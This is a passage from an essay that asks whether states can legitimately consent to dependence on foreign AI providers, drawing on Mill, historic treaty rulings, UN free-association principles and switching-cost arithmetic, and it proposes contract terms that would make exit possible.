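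It is harder to say who has the authority to agree to dependence. A health minister can buy software for clinics without a referendum, but dependence usually comes from hundreds of such purchases. The tax office and the schools sign separate contracts with the same foreign supplier, and no one ever decides that the country should be unable to manage without it. Network power also grows through separate decisions. A people may therefore have agreed to every contract without agreeing to the dependence that the contracts produce.

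Every government binds later generations, who cannot agree in advance, when it borrows money or builds a nuclear power station. We accept this partly because they can repay the debt or close the plant. Binding them to something they cannot undo is much harder to justify.

### Mill on selling oneself

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a man's agreement to sell himself as a slave should not bind him. Mill reasons that we normally let people do as they like in matters that concern only themselves out of respect for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concludes that freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

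Mill had given a more general reason in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). We presume that people judge their own interests best because they learn from experience. The presumption fails when someone decides before having that experience and is not allowed to reverse the decision afterwards. This reason seems even stronger for peoples, since those who live with a decision may not be those who made it.

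A state that buys AI, however, gives up far less than a slave does. Mill thought people should generally be free to withdraw from their engagements, but he made an exception for those concerning "money or money's worth", which would cover most software contracts. He would probably have held a country to a ten-year contract for translation software. His argument about slavery applies better to an agreement that lets a foreign firm's model decide who receives benefits and leaves the state no way to take those decisions back.

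The ability to leave also makes up for failures in the other conditions. If a people misunderstood the terms, or its minister had no right to accept them, the people can correct the mistake by leaving.

### Two rulings on binding treaties

International law has generally been more willing than Mill to hold parties to their agreements. In March 1921 German officials refused to let an English steamship, the Wimbledon, enter the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for Poland, which had been fighting Soviet Russia. Germany was neutral, and its orders banned such cargoes, but the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of every nation at peace with Germany. The German government argued that it could not give up its rights as a neutral in advance, because they were an essential part of its sovereignty.

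In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty when it promises to do something or refrain from it, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". By this reasoning, a state that commits itself to a foreign AI provider for thirty years is exercising its sovereignty.

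The Court also cited the Suez and Panama canals to show that states had accepted permanent partial limits on their sovereignty. In 1903 Panama had granted the United States "in perpetuity the use, occupation and control" of the land around its canal. This precedent is less reassuring than the judges suggested, because Panama's signatory, Philippe Bunau-Varilla, was a Frenchman with an interest in the old canal company who hurried to sign before the Panamanian delegation reached Washington. Panamanians resented the treaty for decades, and the United States handed over the canal at the end of 1999. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war. Both treaties were legally binding, but neither meets the conditions above.

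A case eight years later seems to point the other way. In March 1931 Germany and Austria agreed to plan a customs union, with a common tariff and no duties on most trade between them. But in 1922, while other governments were arranging to rescue it from financial collapse, Austria had promised not to grant any state special advantages that would threaten its economic independence. The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Customs Regime Between Germany and Austria* (1931) finds, by eight votes to seven, that the union would break this promise. The ruling had little effect because both governments had dropped the plan two days earlier, as a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1931).

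The majority hardly explained how the customs union would threaten Austria. It admitted that Austria would remain a separate state and could leave the union after three years. The seven dissenters objected that almost every treaty restricts a state's power, and that nobody had shown that customs unions endanger the states that join them.

One judge in the majority, the Italian lawyer Anzilotti, did offer an explanation. *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti* says that a state is legally dependent only if another state has authority over it. Every country depends on others in practice, and this does not affect its legal independence. But a legally independent state can still do something that puts its independence at risk. The German economy was much stronger than the Austrian, and many people in both countries already wanted to unite them. Anzilotti therefore expected the customs union to push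 Austria towards absorption, whatever the agreement said about leaving. He thought a similar union with Czechoslovakia would probably have been harmless, and that the union with Germany would have been less dangerous if other countries had joined.

Both rulings hold a state to an earlier promise, so the 1931 opinion should not be read as protecting Austrians from their own choice. Anzilotti says that international law normally leaves a country free to give up its independence, and even its existence. Austria was an exception because the peace treaties restricted it in the interest of Europe as a whole. A dependent state that had made no such promise could not use the 1931 opinion to escape an agreement with an AI provider.

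Anzilotti's reasoning is still useful outside a courtroom. It suggests that the risk of an agreement depends on how unequal the partners are, where their relationship is already heading and how many others take part, as well as on the exit clause. Ten countries that buy AI together from several suppliers probably run less risk than one country that signs the same terms with a single leading supplier.

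### The freedom to change one's status

The United Nations came closer to recognizing a right to reverse a choice of dependence. The day after it adopted Resolution 1514, the General Assembly passed Resolution 1541, *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation exists…* (1960), which names three ways a colony can achieve full self-government: independence, free association with an independent state, and integration into one.

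Integration requires an informed vote by all adults, followed by equal citizenship and representation at every level of government. Free association also requires an informed and democratic choice, but the people must keep the freedom to change their status later by democratic means, which the resolution does not require for integration. The difference makes sense because integrated citizens can help vote out the government that rules them, while an associated people has no vote in its larger partner's elections and so needs to be able to leave.

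Citizens of a dependent state have no vote in the leading AI state's elections either. The resolution was written for colonies and puts no duty on a software company, but the reason behind it seems to apply here.

The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia chose free association with the United States, which had administered them for the UN since 1947. Under a compact that voters had to approve and that took effect in 1986, the islands governed themselves, while the United States took responsibility for their defence and gave them money. *Title Four* of the original text allowed the United States to end the compact on six months' notice, and required an island government to end it if its people voted to leave. According to an official analysis archived by the human rights group ICAAD, such a vote needed three months' notice, and the compact would last at least three months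 after the result.

A people could therefore leave in little more than half a year, but the compact's defence provisions would stay in force until its fifteenth anniversary, whatever the voters decided. The United States had made withdrawal easiest on the matters where it had least to lose. The Marshall Islands have since adopted an amended compact.

Palau, a neighbouring group of islands, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a choice was free. Its voters approved a similar compact in November 1993, in the eighth plebiscite on the question, with 68 percent in favour. According to *Independence of Colonial Peoples*, they had changed the constitution a year earlier so that a simple majority was enough. The compact had previously needed 75 percent because it conflicted with Palau's ban on nuclear weapons. Most voters had supported the compact in the earlier plebiscites too, and they were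 entitled to change their own constitution. Still, one could say that the United States and its supporters kept asking until they got the answer they wanted. This is less troubling if the people can also change their minds after saying yes.

### How free renewals add up

A right to leave is worth little if leaving costs too much, and that cost can rise without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose a country buys an AI service on renewable contracts, and a rival would always supply it on the original terms. Switching is free at first but costs 2 units more each year, because officials build more software around the service and the people who remember how to work without it retire.

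After five years, leaving costs 10 units. Suppose the provider now proposes terms that would cost the country 9 units more over the next contract than the rival's terms. The country will stay, because leaving is better only if the new terms are worse by more than 10. The loss need not be money. If the provider demands the repeal of a privacy law, and the government thinks repeal would do 9 units of harm, it will repeal the law. Nobody threatened the government at any renewal, and it chose the better option each time. Yet in the first year it would have rejected the same demand at once.

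Economists who study switching costs, such as Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, have a partial answer. Sellers who expect to profit from customers later often compete for them with early discounts. If the provider expected to gain 10 in the end, it might have offered a discount of nearly that much in the first year, so the country would already have been compensated. This is a good answer when the customer is a family or a firm, but in a state, the ministers who enjoyed the discount may have left office before the provider collects its gain. The discount also depends on sellers competing at the start, and the leader's government, which gains power over the country too, paid nothing for that power.

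Suppose the country protects itself by spending 1 unit a year on keeping a second supplier ready and its own staff in practice, so that leaving never costs more than 2. After five years it has spent 5 to reduce the most it can lose from 10 to 2. Judged by cost alone, this is worthwhile only if the chance that the provider will take the full amount is above five in eight. A sensible government might think the risk much smaller and spend the money on nurses instead. Becoming locked in is therefore not always a mistake, though someone who objects to domination will still object to it, however small the risk.

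Singh and Sengupta model such choices more formally. They assume that openness to foreign technology brings large benefits at first and smaller ones later, while the risk grows in proportion to openness. The best policy is to open up until the next small gain no longer outweighs the added risk, which usually happens somewhere between isolation and complete reliance. Each country may decide how much weight to give sovereignty. But the model treats the risk from a given amount of openness as fixed. When leaving gets harder every year, a level of openness that was right when the contract was signed may be wrong several renewals later.

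### The charge of paternalism

These arguments could be insulting to poor states. A philosopher in a rich country seems to be telling a minister in a poor one that her signature doesn't count because her people are too needy or too badly informed to consent. The League of Nations' trustees said similar things about the peoples in their charge. If anyone acted on these arguments by refusing to sell her the service, patients in her clinics would suffer.

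Mill's rule against enforcing slavery contracts faces the same charge. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1972 that the rule is paternalist, since it overrides what a person wants now to preserve his freedom later. In 2000 Seana Shiffrin suggested that when a court refuses to enforce an exploitative contract, it may be declining to help the stronger party exploit someone, rather than protecting the weaker party from a bad choice. The English court, for instance, did not think the ship's master had been foolish to accept the tug.

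The same distinction applies to AI. The objection to lock-in concerns what the provider may demand once a state has bought its service, and the state's own people should decide whether to press it. The objection does not entitle anyone to stop a poor state from buying what it wants. If a poor country understands the risk and prefers the clinics, outsiders should respect its choice.

Powerful states also insist on the right to leave agreements. The United States kept the right to end the Pacific compacts, and Britain used its right to leave the European Union. Few people would take such a clause to mean that Americans or Britons cannot manage their own affairs. Assuming that poor countries will not want an exit clause is more patronizing than including one.

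### Terms that would remove the complaint

If the trouble is mainly that a people cannot leave or cannot control what it has agreed to, a contract can remove most of it. The terms would include:

1. A notice period longer than the country would need to switch to another supplier.
2. A working copy of the model on the country's own computers, which it may go on using after the contract ends.
3. Records and software in formats that a rival can use, with help to move them at the provider's expense.
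4. No demands about laws or policies unconnected with the service.
5. No change to a model that makes official decisions until local staff have tested and accepted it.
6. Arbitrators appointed by both sides, with compensation for a wrongful cut-off.
7. An expiry date, after which parliament debates the country's dependence as a whole and votes again.
8. The signature of the leader's government as well as the provider's.

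Some of these terms are already common. Software buyers often have a neutral party hold a copy of the program in case the seller goes bankrupt. The EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud companies to let customers switch providers and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. The planned Austro-German union would have had an arbitration committee with equal numbers from each side, and either country could have left early if a decision harmed its vital economic interests. Unlike the EU, a small state cannot impose such rules alone, but several small states could together refuse to sign without them.

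Other terms would carry risks for the provider. A copy of an advanced model can be stolen, and a leading provider could fairly refuse to put its best tool for finding software weaknesses on a computer it cannot guard. It might offer an older model instead, or the country could keep an open-weight model in reserve. Neither would match the service the country had lost, but the clinics could keep working.

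The leader may ask why it owes its customers any terms at all, since it need not sell to them. But the tug master could also have sailed past, and that did not entitle him to £1,000. Someone who is free to offer no help can still wrong people by exploiting their need when he does offer it. Terms that are too demanding might lead providers to ignore poor countries, however, which is a good reason to begin with the least demanding ones, such as usable formats and a ban on unrelated demands.

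The US government's signature matters most, because no contract with Anthropic could have prevented the order of June 2026. Washington might answer that it cannot give up in advance its control over exports that affect national security. Germany made a similar argument about its neutrality, and the Court's reply, that a state able to make treaties can promise access, applies to strong states as well as weak ones. The clause on the Kiel Canal could serve as a model for the wording, since it guaranteed passage to nations at peace with Germany and left Germany free to shut out its enemies.

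In November 1936 Hitler's government repudiated the Versailles clauses on German waterways, including the Kiel Canal, and the other powers did little more than protest. If a country can obtain a working copy of the model, that copy is probably worth more than a treaty promising access to it.
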